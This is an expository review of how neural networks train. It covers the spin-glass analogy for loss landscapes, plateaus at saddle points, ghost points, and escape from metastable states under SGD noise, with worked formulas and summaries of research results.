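Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that the connection between neural networks and spin glasses rests on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". They treated inputs as independent because they knew of no theory that could handle the dependence, and relied on experiments to show that the two systems still behave alike. The next year, in *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked other researchers whether some of the assumptions could be removed. *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes*, which LeCun and Ben Arous also co-authored, goes further and calls the two systems "not mathematically analogous". It suggests that both might be examples of a more general, as yet unidentified phenomenon.

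Kawaguchi took up the open problem in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), dropping most of the assumptions but keeping weaker forms of two, including the independence of path activity from the input. Kawaguchi proved that, under these assumptions, every local minimum of a nonlinear network is global. The theorem cannot hold for ReLU networks in general, because the six-unit ReLU network described earlier has a certified bad minimum. The independence assumption excludes the behaviour that produces such minima. The theorem also differs from the original argument, in which minima exist at many heights, so even the shape of the simplified landscape depends on which assumptions one keeps.

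Other researchers extended the analogy to more kinds of networks, but its main weakness remained. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) extends it beyond ReLU, but still treats networks as random functions. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) covers networks with shortcut connections, using four approximations like those above. Shortcuts create paths of different lengths, so these networks correspond to a mixed spin-glass model, in which spins interact in groups of several sizes.

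### Why descent stops at the threshold

Counting minima does not show which ones a search will reach. In the p-spin model with a single p, the link between the landscape and the search is unusually direct. The energy falls quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears the threshold, because fewer directions lead downhill and their slopes become gentler. According to *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (2022), the distance to the threshold shrinks in proportion to t^(−2/3), where t is the time since the start. Reducing this distance tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as long.

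The search slows as it runs out of downhill directions and is left with nearly flat ones. It crosses no barriers during this slowdown. *An investigation of the hidden structure of states* describes the system as drifting among threshold states without settling in one. Deeper minima exist, but high barriers separate them. *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (2019) notes that these barriers grow in proportion to N, so the time needed to cross them grows exponentially with N.

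Choromanska and colleagues wrote that gradient descent gets trapped near the threshold, and cited their own experiments as evidence. Cugliandolo and Kurchan had predicted in 1993 that the p-spin model would stop at this energy. In *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023), Sellke proved their prediction for descent with a little random noise. In a large system, noisy descent gets arbitrarily close to the threshold if the noise is weak enough and the run is long enough, but it does not go below the threshold in any time that does not grow with N. The proof does not cover descent without noise.

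In mixed models, by contrast, barely stable minima occur over a broad range of energies, as *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (2023) finds. *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) reports that gradient descent in these models stops above the threshold energy. In simulations that Sellke discusses, the final energy depended on the starting temperature. Even if the mapping were exact for residual networks, it would not give them a single energy at which training should stop.

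The p-spin energy also consists entirely of noise, which limits the argument because training data usually contain a pattern to learn. Bonnaire and colleagues review a model whose energy includes a hidden signal as well as noise. If the signal is strong enough, gradient descent first approaches the threshold, then finds a single downhill direction that points partly towards the signal, and the energy drops sharply. This can happen while exponentially many bad minima still exist. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) concludes that their number alone is "not sufficient to trap the dynamics of gradient descent". A network could therefore train well for a reason the pure p-spin model leaves out.

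### Evidence from trained networks

Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The final test losses varied less from run to run in larger networks, even after rescaling to make the averages comparable. Energies in their spin-glass simulations also clustered more tightly as N increased.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears. These networks had one hidden layer, so each path had two weights and the corresponding model has p = 2. That model has only two minima, which are equally deep, rather than a band of minima at different heights. The experiment supports the practical claim that large networks give consistent results, but it does not test the layered landscape that is supposed to explain this consistency.

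A p-spin system at the threshold has an energy above the minimum, and a network in the same position would have a training loss above the minimum. Choromanska and colleagues argued that this hardly affects performance on unseen data. The correlation between training loss and test loss across runs fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. Some decline is expected as training losses become more alike, because small differences between them predict less about test loss. The result suggests that training loss is of limited use for choosing among these solutions. It does not establish the paper's further claim that the global minimum often leads to overfitting, and double descent shows that networks large enough to fit the training data exactly can still do well on unseen data.

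Sagun and colleagues looked for a threshold in neural networks by training student networks on the outputs of a teacher network trained on MNIST. The training loss levelled off near 0.017 even in students at least as large as the teacher, which they took as a sign of a floor above the global minimum. This result is hard to interpret because the teacher's outputs were probabilities. If the students were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, as the teacher was, even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a positive loss, because the teacher spread some probability over more than one digit.

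*Comparing Dynamics* compares neural networks directly with p-spin systems, and its results count against the spin-glass explanation. Training from random weights resembles suddenly cooling a hot material, and a p-spin system cooled this way stays near its threshold energy. The overparameterised networks instead reached a training loss close to zero, the lowest possible value. A p-spin system with as many spins as these networks had weights would take exponentially long to reach the bottom of its landscape. One network's loss did level off well above zero, and its motion resembled that of a glass, but only when the researchers cut it to 10 hidden units, whereas the spin-glass mapping is meant for large networks.

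This objection undermines the explanation but not the practical claim, since reaching zero is better than stopping 1.5% short. The p-spin landscape has a gap between the threshold and the bottom that no feasible search can close, and these networks had no such gap.

### What survives

The useful part of the argument does not depend on the mapping. In a large class of random functions of many variables, a point with zero gradient and a high function value almost always has some downhill direction. Minima become common only near the bottom, where their heights are similar. This is a reason to expect that training a large network will encounter saddles at high loss and minima of similar quality at low loss. It does not prove this for any real network, because a real network's loss is not a random function of this kind.

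Research on spin glasses and neural networks has since focused more on which solutions an algorithm can reach. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) emphasises rare regions where many solutions lie close together. A count dominated by the most common minima can miss these regions, even if training ends in them.

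## Saddle points and plateaus

A saddle point is unstable because the loss falls in at least one direction, but it can still slow training for a long time. Near the saddle, the slope is almost zero even in the downhill direction, so gradient descent moves away in very small steps.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use an example with two weights,

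L(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2.

This is Farid's two-valley example lowered by 1/4, so the saddle at the origin has a loss of 0 and the two minima have a loss of −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step near the origin shrinks x by 10% and enlarges y by almost 10%. If x starts at 0 and y at 0.001, y takes 48 steps to reach 0.1, and by then the loss has fallen only 2% of the way to its minimum. After another 19 steps, it has fallen nearly halfway.

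In general, suppose the loss curves downwards with curvature −γ in one direction, and the weights start a small distance y₀ from the saddle in that direction. The number of steps needed to get away is roughly

ln(δ/y₀) / (ηγ),

where η is the learning rate and δ is the distance at which the loss begins to fall visibly. Halving the learning rate or the curvature doubles the wait. The starting distance matters less, because it enters through a logarithm. In the example, starting a thousand times closer adds only about 72 steps. The weights climb nothing on the way out, unlike weights that leave a metastable state.

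### The argument that saddles outnumber minima

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points were the main obstacle to training large networks, although many researchers at the time blamed local minima. They pointed out that the plateau around a saddle point can give the false impression that training has reached a local minimum.

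At a minimum, the function curves upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions at a zero-gradient point curved up or down independently and with equal probability, all of them would curve upwards about once in 10³⁰ cases. Dauphin and colleagues relied on a more careful calculation that Bray and Dean had made for random functions in 2007. In that calculation, as in the p-spin model, saddles occur at high values of the function and minima occur near the bottom.

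To see whether neural networks behave the same way, Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searched for zero-gradient points with Newton's method. The points with higher loss had a larger share of downhill directions. The eigenvalues did not follow the distribution that the random-function theory predicts, but they shifted in the predicted direction, and many were close to zero. However, Frye and colleagues later found that such searches can stop where the gradient is not zero, so some of the points may not have been saddles.

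Newton's method moves towards saddle points because it divides the step in each direction by the curvature there. This speeds up progress along shallow valleys, but negative curvature reverses the step and sends it uphill towards the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead, which keeps the step pointing downhill and still lengthens it where the loss is nearly flat. In their experiments, this method outperformed ordinary ones on some deep and recurrent networks. Exact versions of such methods are impractical for large networks because the computation per step grows with at least the square of the number of weights. The team therefore used an approximation.

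The delay in a training run depends on which saddles the run approaches and how closely. Neither can be determined from the number of saddles, but researchers have calculated both for some simple networks.

### One feature at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of a linear network with one hidden layer. The loss of such a network has saddles but no bad minima, so bad minima cannot be the cause of any plateau.

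Their method splits the task into separate features. A feature is a pattern in the inputs that predicts a pattern in the correct answers, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. The network represents a feature through a product of two weights, u = ab, where a leads from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b leads from there to the output pattern. The feature's share of the loss is ½(s − u)². If the inputs are uncorrelated and the features do not interfere with one another, gradient descent with small steps changes the weights according to

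τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate and t counts passes through the training data. Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other. When both are tiny, both grow slowly, and at a = b = 0 the network is exactly at a saddle. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the equations combine into

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

The solution is an S-shaped curve. The time it takes to reach half strength from a starting value u₀ is

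t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

For s = 1, this gives 3.5τ from u₀ = 0.001 and 6.9τ from u₀ = 0.000001. Each thousandfold reduction in the starting value therefore adds about 3.5τ, or about 3,500 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001. Once the rise begins, its speed no longer depends on the starting value, and going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes about 2.2τ.

Weaker features take longer:

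| Feature strength | Time to half strength from 0.001 | Time to half strength from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5τ | 6.9τ |
| 0.5 | 6.2τ | 13.1τ |
| 0.1 | 23.0τ | 57.6τ |

In a network with all three features and the smaller starting value, the loss would fall in steps, from 0.63 to 0.13 when the network learns the strongest feature, then to 0.005, and finally to zero. The last plateau would last more than 40τ, long enough for an engineer to conclude that training has finished. The training loss on that plateau is still above its minimum, but the network's performance on unseen data depends on whether the missing feature is a real pattern or an accident of the sample.

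Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated networks that started from small random weights, where features do interfere. The training set had 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features arranged in a tree-like hierarchy. The formula approximated the learning curves of the linear network and a network with S-shaped tanh units reasonably well. Saxe and colleagues caution that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

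### The symmetric phase

A different plateau occurs when hidden units start out too similar. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) analyses a student network that learns to copy a teacher network from a new random example at every step. Both networks add up the outputs of hidden units with S-shaped activation functions, and only the weights into the student's hidden units are trained. As in Safran and Shamir's version of the problem, a student on the plateau falls short in all three senses of "optimum".

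When the student and teacher have three units each, the student quickly reaches a state in which all its units overlap about equally with all three teacher units. Its error there is 0.0203 in the limit of small learning rates, compared with 0.5 for a student whose weights are all zero. The student has learned what the teacher units have in common, and can improve only if each of its units begins to copy a different teacher unit.

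Units that are exactly alike receive identical gradients, so gradient descent can't separate them. The escape depends on small differences left over from the random start. Near the symmetric state, a slight preference of one student unit for one teacher unit grows exponentially. For K units, the number of examples per input weight in which it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) is

(1/η)(π/2K)(2K − 1)^½(2K + 1)^(3/2).

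With three units and a learning rate of 0.1, this is about 217. Saad and Solla drew the starting overlaps from values no larger than 10⁻¹². Growing from 10⁻¹² to 0.1 takes about 25 such periods, or roughly 5,500 examples per input weight. When the number of units K is large, the formula approaches 2πK/η, so units in larger networks take longer to separate.

The loss barely changes as the escape begins, because the first differences between units do not affect it to first order. The overlaps between student and teacher show the change sooner. In a network with no known teacher, an engineer could instead check whether the hidden units' weights are growing less alike. Units can also grow more alike, because SGD noise can pull similar ones together and leave them as lasting duplicates.

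*Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* reports similar plateaus in simulations of SGD on a fixed training set instead of fresh examples. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that gradient descent takes longer to separate the student's hidden units when the teacher's units are more alike. Natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs, showed no plateau at very low learning rates.

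### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proposes a single explanation for these plateaus. It argues that a network in training often behaves like a sequence of smaller networks, each with a few more working units than the last. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that an image network slides across its input) or an attention head (a part of a transformer that selects which positions in the input to combine).

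Every zero-gradient point of a narrow network reappears in a wider one, for example with an idle or duplicated unit added. The best solution a one-unit network can find is usually poor, and in a wider network it typically becomes a saddle.

Second, training preserves certain relations between weights. Two identical units stay identical, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero. In ReLU networks, two units with proportional weights stay proportional. While such a relation holds, the wide network can compute only functions that a narrower one could. The wide network can therefore move from the saddle of a one-unit network to the saddle of a two-unit network while using only two effective units.

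Third, the weights have to come close to such a path, which happens when some grow much faster than others. Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two causes.

In linear networks, the cause is the data, because stronger features grow faster, as in the formula above. If the weights start at a typical size ε and the two strongest features have strengths s₁ and s₂, the second feature has reached a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the first reaches order 1. For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.03 if the second feature is half as strong as the first. If it is 90% as strong, it reaches about 0.5, and the two steps of the staircase merge.

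In simplified attention layers, the heads learn one at a time because their starting weights differ. Each unit grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so a small lead widens. For example, if two units follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. One head therefore learns while the others remain small.

This difference leads to predictions that the paper's simulations confirm:

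- Adding units hardly changes the plateaus of a linear network. Adding heads shortens those of linear attention, because with more random starting values the leader has a smaller lead.
- Making all features equally strong removes every plateau of a linear network except the first. In linear attention, it shortens the plateaus but does not remove them.
- Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus in both.

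Plateaus can occur even without small initial weights. In a linear network whose initial weights are large but low-rank, the loss drops rapidly at first and goes through plateaus later in training.

The sequence of saddles does not appear if the random starting weights are large enough to keep training away from them, or if a single unit can already solve the task. It also does not appear in two-layer tanh networks. Their weights line up early in training, as in a linear network, but tanh units with proportional weights do not stay proportional, so nothing guides the weights to the next saddle. This limits how far Saxe and colleagues' earlier tanh result generalises.

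The mathematics also has gaps. The results on embedded points and persistent relations cover deep networks and standard attention, but the analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks and linear attention. That analysis assumes very small steps without noise, and parts of it are heuristic. Several deep networks showed the same staircase in simulations, but the paper offers only a conjecture about it. Stalled transformer tasks may therefore have other causes. The paper also leaves open whether its list of zero-gradient points is complete. If it is, a network on any plateau of this kind would compute the same function as a smaller one. An engineer could check this by removing the idle or duplicate units, adjusting the rest, and comparing the outputs.

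### Certain escape, uncertain speed

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random starting weights almost never converges to a strict saddle, a saddle where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The result requires a learning rate below 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of the loss in every direction.

In their two-weight example, gradient descent reaches the saddle only from starting points with y exactly zero. These points form a line, and a random point in the plane has zero probability of lying on it. For a general loss, the points near a strict saddle that lead into it also form a surface with zero volume. Below the limit on the learning rate, each gradient step is reversible, so the surface still has zero volume when traced back through any number of earlier steps. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that form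 continuous lines or surfaces, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends it to several other training methods.

A year later, Du, Lee and colleagues constructed a smooth loss on which gradient descent from ordinary random starting weights needs exponentially many steps to get near a minimum (*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, 2017).

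The construction places saddles in a row. At the first, the loss curves downwards along x₁ and upwards along x₂; at the second, it curves downwards along x₂. Near the first saddle, x₁ grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηγ per step while x₂ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηL, where γ and L now set the downward and upward curvature. The longer the network takes to leave the first saddle, the closer it gets to the second when it arrives there. The time from the start of training until it leaves the second saddle is at least (L + γ)/γ times the time until it leaves the first.

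The same happens at each later saddle. For the values in the paper's proof, the factor is about 3.7. With ten saddles, reaching the minimum takes roughly 3.7⁹, or more than 100,000, times as long as leaving the first saddle.

The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues describe where training ends after unlimited time, while Du and colleagues describe how long it takes. The probability of staying at one of these saddles forever is zero, but escaping can take longer than any practical training run. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey, also warns against reading Lee and colleagues' theorem as a guarantee of speed. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found exponential delays with only two weights, so they don't require a long row of saddles.

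Du and colleagues' comparison method avoids the problem in their example by adding a small random push whenever the gradient becomes small. The push restores x₂ to a reasonable size, so every saddle takes about the same time to leave, and the total time grows only polynomially with the number of weights. In simulations with 5 and 10 weights, the plateaus of plain gradient descent grew longer with each saddle, while those of the perturbed method stayed about the same length.

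This worst case occurs only when training first suppresses a direction and later depends on it. That does not happen in the idealised linear network of Saxe and colleagues, because its weaker features keep growing slowly while it learns the stronger ones. Its delays are roughly proportional to 1/s and do not multiply from one saddle to the next.

Du and colleagues expect that SGD, like gradient descent, can take exponential time to escape saddle points in the worst case, unless its noise has some minimum strength in every direction. Lee and colleagues note that noise from sampling examples often lacks this property.

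### Degenerate points, where the noise dies out

A zero-gradient point is degenerate if at least one Hessian eigenvalue is zero. Lee and colleagues' theorem still applies if another eigenvalue is negative, but not if every downhill path starts in a direction of zero curvature. The theorem therefore does not cover the origin of the earlier three-weight loss, ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)².

The delay at this kind of degenerate saddle is far longer than at an ordinary saddle. If all the weights have the same small value w, they grow at a rate proportional to w in a two-weight product and to w² in a three-weight product. Starting from w = 0.001, the two-weight product reaches half strength after 6.9τ and the three-weight product after about 1,000τ. Starting from 0.000001, the times are 13.8τ and about a million τ. An engineer could therefore distinguish the two kinds of saddle by repeating the run with starting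 weights ten times smaller, which adds a fixed delay at an ordinary saddle but makes the delay ten times longer at a degenerate one. The delay is partly due to small starting weights, and Saxe and colleagues found a special class of starting weights for which even very deep linear networks have only a limited delay.

SGD noise helps little, because it also fades at such points. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies this effect in models with one or two weights. In a simple case, a model with weights u and v outputs p(u, v)x for an input x, and the targets are random noise around zero. If the inputs have variance 1, the loss is p²/2 plus a constant. The gradient from any batch is the gradient of p multiplied by a number that varies with the batch, so the noise vanishes where the gradient of p is zero.

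If p = uv, the loss is lowest all along the line u = 0. The gradient of p is not zero on that line, so each batch still pushes u to one side or the other. Off the line, the loss slopes towards v = 0, so the weights zigzag towards the origin. If p = u²v, the gradient of p is zero everywhere on the line, so every batch gives a loss gradient of exactly zero. The weights then stay where they are, although no barrier blocks them.

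In the article's simulations, SGD behaved in these two ways. With a fully flat line, the distance between the weights and the most degenerate point stopped changing. The article explains this by showing that, near the critical points of such models, the noise strength in each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, so flat directions receive almost no noise.

Every point on the line in this example has the same loss and computes the same function, so the trapped weights are not suboptimal. The effect matters more when the flat region lies at a higher loss, as at the origin of the three-weight example, where the gradient of every batch is also zero. To detect such a region, an engineer can measure both the average gradient and how much gradients vary between batches. If both are close to zero while the loss is clearly above its best known value, ordinary SGD barely moves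 the weights. Perturbing a copy of the weights then helps to distinguish a flat region from a minimum.

These are very small models whose outputs are linear in the input. In large networks, the exact relation between noise and curvature is less certain.

### Ghost points

Training can also slow down where the gradient is never zero. If a minimum and a neighbouring hump merge and disappear as the loss function changes, they leave behind a gentle slope that mathematicians call a ghost.

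Gradient descent can slow down in a region that has no minimum. An example is the function that Frye and colleagues used to show how searches go wrong, which varies with x as x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. If the last term were 5x, the function would have a maximum at x = 1 and a minimum at x = 1.79. As the coefficient rises to 5.66, the two merge at x = √2. Just above that value there is no minimum there, but gradient descent still slows down near √2. The time to cross is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the smallest slope along the way, so a slope 100 times gentler takes ten times as long to cross.

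Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *A ghost mechanism*, studied ghosts of a different kind, in the activity of a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself as it runs. Their ghost is a state in which this activity almost stops, while the weights are fixed. The network has to output 0 until time T and then switch to 1. In their simplest model, the activity x starts at 0 and follows

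dx/dt = x² + r,

where r is the only trainable weight. When r is negative, x settles at a resting point and the output never switches. When r is slightly positive, no resting point exists, but x lingers near zero before shooting upwards at time π/(2√r). The best value, r = π²/(4T²), makes this happen exactly at T. The ghost is therefore part of the correct solution, and the training loss drops abruptly as it forms.

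If r falls below a quarter of its best value, the output does not switch before the trial ends at 2T. In the idealised model, small changes to r then do not affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and training stops. Dinc and colleagues call this the no-learning zone. Because the gradient does not shrink to zero at the best value of r, too high a learning rate can push r from there into this zone. For T = 100, the upper limit on the learning rate is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

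Larger networks also got stuck in the no-learning zone. Of 100 recurrent networks with 100 neurons each, 74 learned the task at some point, but 54 were in the zone at the end, so at least 28 must have learned the task and then lost it. This state is suboptimal by all three standards, since the network has a high loss and never produces the required switch. Dinc and colleagues got the stuck networks out of the zone by making the output respond more gradually to the activity, which restored a usable gradient.

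Ghosts in the activity can be detected by holding the weights fixed and measuring how fast the network's state changes. At a ghost, the speed is very low but not zero, and no resting point exists there. The two can be hard to tell apart numerically, because a long delay T requires a speed so low that search programs may wrongly report a resting point. Dinc and colleagues therefore used exact calculation to count the resting points after every epoch in the simplest model, a recurrent network whose activity reduces to a single variable. The count stayed at one throughout a successful run, so the ghost had formed without any resting point appearing or disappearing. In a run with a higher learning rate, new resting points appeared, and the gradient then fell almost to zero. The corresponding check in the loss landscape is whether the gradient stays small but clearly nonzero and keeps a steady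 direction as the weights pass through the slow region.

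## Metastable states and escape by noise

A system in a metastable state recovers quickly from small disturbances, but noise takes much longer to carry it over a barrier into another state. Metastability describes how long a state lasts, and the next state may be better or worse.

Farid's two-valley loss, lowered by 1/4, is U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, with a barrier of 0.25 between the valleys. Near either minimum, a small displacement shrinks by a factor of e in half a unit of time. With weak noise, the system takes hundreds or thousands of units of time to cross the barrier.

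### The Kramers law

Suppose the system moves downhill while steady random kicks disturb it:

dx = −U′(x) dt + √(2T) dW,

where T is the temperature. The Kramers law gives the mean time to cross from a minimum at a over a barrier whose top is at b:

τ ≈ 2π / √(U″(a) |U″(b)|) × exp(ΔU/T),

where ΔU is the height of the barrier. In the example, the second derivatives are 2 and −1, so τ ≈ 4.44 exp(0.25/T). This is about 660 at T = 0.05 and 98,000 at T = 0.025. Halving the temperature makes the wait about 150 times longer.

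Berglund (2011) reviews the proofs in *Kramers' law*. One approach treats escape as a series of attempts, each with a tiny chance of success. After a failed attempt the system falls back, and its chance of escaping does not depend on how long it has already waited. When the noise is weak, the waiting times therefore follow an exponential distribution, in which about 5% of runs wait more than three times the mean and about 10% escape within a tenth of it. An engineer can check for this by repeating a run from the same weights with different random batches. Delays at an ordinary saddle vary less because they depend only logarithmically on the starting distance.

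With many weights, the relevant barrier is the lowest pass out of the basin. The factor in front of the exponential also depends on how wide the pass is relative to the valley. If the pass is one-hundredth as curved as the valley in one sideways direction, the mean wait is one-tenth as long. Because this factor does not depend on temperature, a plot of ln τ against 1/T (an Arrhenius plot) is a straight line whose slope is the barrier height.

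The formula fails if any of these curvatures is zero, because it then gives a wait of zero or infinity. Berglund and Gentz (2008) derive a corrected factor for such cases in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*. Neural network losses have many nearly flat directions, so the uncorrected factor is unreliable for them even where the exponential part of the formula holds.

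### SGD as a source of heat

If single-example gradients vary with the same variance σ² in every direction, the continuous-time approximation of SGD has the form above, with

T = ησ²/(2S),

where η is the learning rate and S the batch size. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps. In the two-valley example, a learning rate of 0.01 with σ²/S = 10 gives T = 0.05 and a mean escape time of about 66,000 steps. Doubling the batch size raises this to about 9.8 million steps. Halving the learning rate instead raises it to about 20 million, because each step also covers half as much time.

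Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove a similar law without the continuous-time approximation in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*. For a small learning rate η, the mean number of steps to reach the global minimum grows as exp(E/η). E depends on the barriers and the noise, and it is zero for every starting point only if there are no bad local minima.

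The largest barrier may lie off the direct route to the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues ran SGD on a function of two variables with three minima in a row. They started from the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and another local minimum on the other. Some runs fell into the other local minimum first, and these slow runs determined the mean time to reach the global minimum. Over 500 runs at each learning rate, the mean closely followed the predicted exponential, although many individual runs were much faster.

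The proof requires noise in every direction. Noise from sampling batches comes from differences between the gradients of the N training examples, which span at most N − 1 directions. A network with more weights than examples therefore cannot get noise in every direction from batch sampling alone.

Two other papers apply large-deviation theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare paths, under different conditions. *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) extends exponential escape times to noise more general than Gaussian noise of fixed strength. *Finite Sample and Large Deviations Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (2024) considers a learning rate that shrinks as 1/n after n steps. It gives a deliberately informal argument that once the weights come close to a minimum late in training, the probability that they leave its neighbourhood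 is exponentially small. This agrees with the Kramers picture, in which lowering the learning rate acts like lowering the temperature and keeps the system in its current state.

### Noise that changes with the loss

For squared error, the gradient from one example is the error on that example multiplied by the gradient of the output. As the errors shrink, so does the SGD noise. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, use this to derive an approximation near a minimum:

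C(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H,

where C is the covariance of single-example gradients and H is the Hessian at the minimum. The noise is thus proportional to the loss and strongest in the most curved directions.

The effect on escape is easiest to see with a single weight. The general exponent, which replaces ΔU/T in the Kramers law, is

(2S/η) ∫ L′(x)/C(x) dx,

taken from the minimum to the top of the barrier. If C is a constant σ², this equals the barrier height divided by T. If C = 2hL, where h is the curvature at the minimum, it becomes (S/ηh) ln(L_b/L_a), where L_a and L_b are the losses at the minimum and at the top. The ratio of the two losses now matters instead of their difference.

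For many weights, Mori and colleagues find an escape time proportional to

(L_b/L_a)^(S/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where h is now the curvature along the escape path and n is the number of directions with clearly nonzero curvature. Suppose the exponent is 7 and the barrier rises 0.1 above the minimum. From a minimum with a loss of 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the power is 128. From a minimum with a loss of 0.01, the ratio is 11 and the power is about 19 million. The Kramers law with fixed noise gives both minima the same exponential factor. At a minimum with zero loss, SGD has no noise and never escapes.

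Mori and colleagues measured the noise in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and on CIFAR-10, and found that it was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on. They tested the escape formula less directly, by training a network with 10 hidden units to tell even digits from odd ones until the loss levelled off near 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size and recorded how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold. The average times over 100 runs followed the predicted power law when they set n to 9, close to their rough estimate of 10. The experiment supports the formula for how the loss fluctuates, but no run had to cross a barrier into another basin.

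Under both the power law and the Kramers law, the logarithm of the escape time is linear in S/η, so a straight Arrhenius plot is not evidence for one over the other.

### Hysteresis in a deep linear network

An experiment on metastability needs a network with known barriers. Deep linear networks have no bad minima in their ordinary loss, but weight decay can create some. Weight decay adds (β/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero.

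Consider a network with three layers of weights and a feature of strength s, as in Saxe and colleagues' analysis. The network represents the feature by a product u of three weights. The penalty is smallest when the layers share the work equally. Each weight is then u^(1/3), the three squares add up to 3u^(2/3), and the feature's share of the penalised loss is

½(u − s)² + (3β/2)u^(2/3).

Near u = 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so u = 0 is a local minimum for every positive β. If β is small enough, a second minimum exists in which the network has learned the feature. A hump separates the two. The slope is zero at the hump and at the second minimum, where u − s + βu^(−1/3) = 0. For s = 0.8, the landscape changes with β as follows:

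| β | Value of u once learned | Loss of learned state minus loss of unlearned state | Barrier out of unlearned state | Barrier out of learned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.557 | −0.087 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.343 | +0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 | 0.200 | +0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

Suppose an engineer trains the network at β = 0 and raises β slowly. The two states have equal loss at β = 0.295, but without noise the network keeps the feature until about 0.351, where the learned state disappears and u drops abruptly from 0.2 to zero. If the engineer then lowers β, the network stays at u = 0 even after the learned state has the lower loss again. The state at a given β depends on the network's history, an effect called hysteresis. Water can similarly stay liquid below its freezing point.

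*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that each feature in such a network has its own transition. Networks with one hidden layer lose their features smoothly, while deeper networks lose them in jumps. The analysis assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, so it describes the states and barriers but not the time to escape.

### Ersoy and Wiesner's trapping experiments

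In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) used hysteresis to trap networks and then timed their escape. Their network had 170 weights in three layers and had to learn two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. Its rank is the number of features it has learned.

They first changed β in small steps and watched the test error. It jumped at β = 0.36 and β = 0.42, close to 0.351 and 0.411, where the two learned states should disappear.

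For the main experiment, they trained on 512 examples at β = 0.32, with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64, and repeated each run with 50 random seeds:

- Networks with random starting weights reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs.
- Networks first trained at β = 0.361, just above the weaker feature's transition, started at rank 1 and stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before moving abruptly to rank 2.
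- Networks first trained at β = 0.43 started at rank 0. They took more than 7,000 epochs to reach rank 1 and more than 10,000 in total to reach rank 2.

Ersoy and Wiesner then measured the mean time to escape the rank-1 state at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005. Its logarithm rose almost linearly with the inverse of the learning rate (R² = 0.991, where 1 means a line fits perfectly). They calculated a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 from the slope, although they put the barrier along the lowest path at only 0.003.

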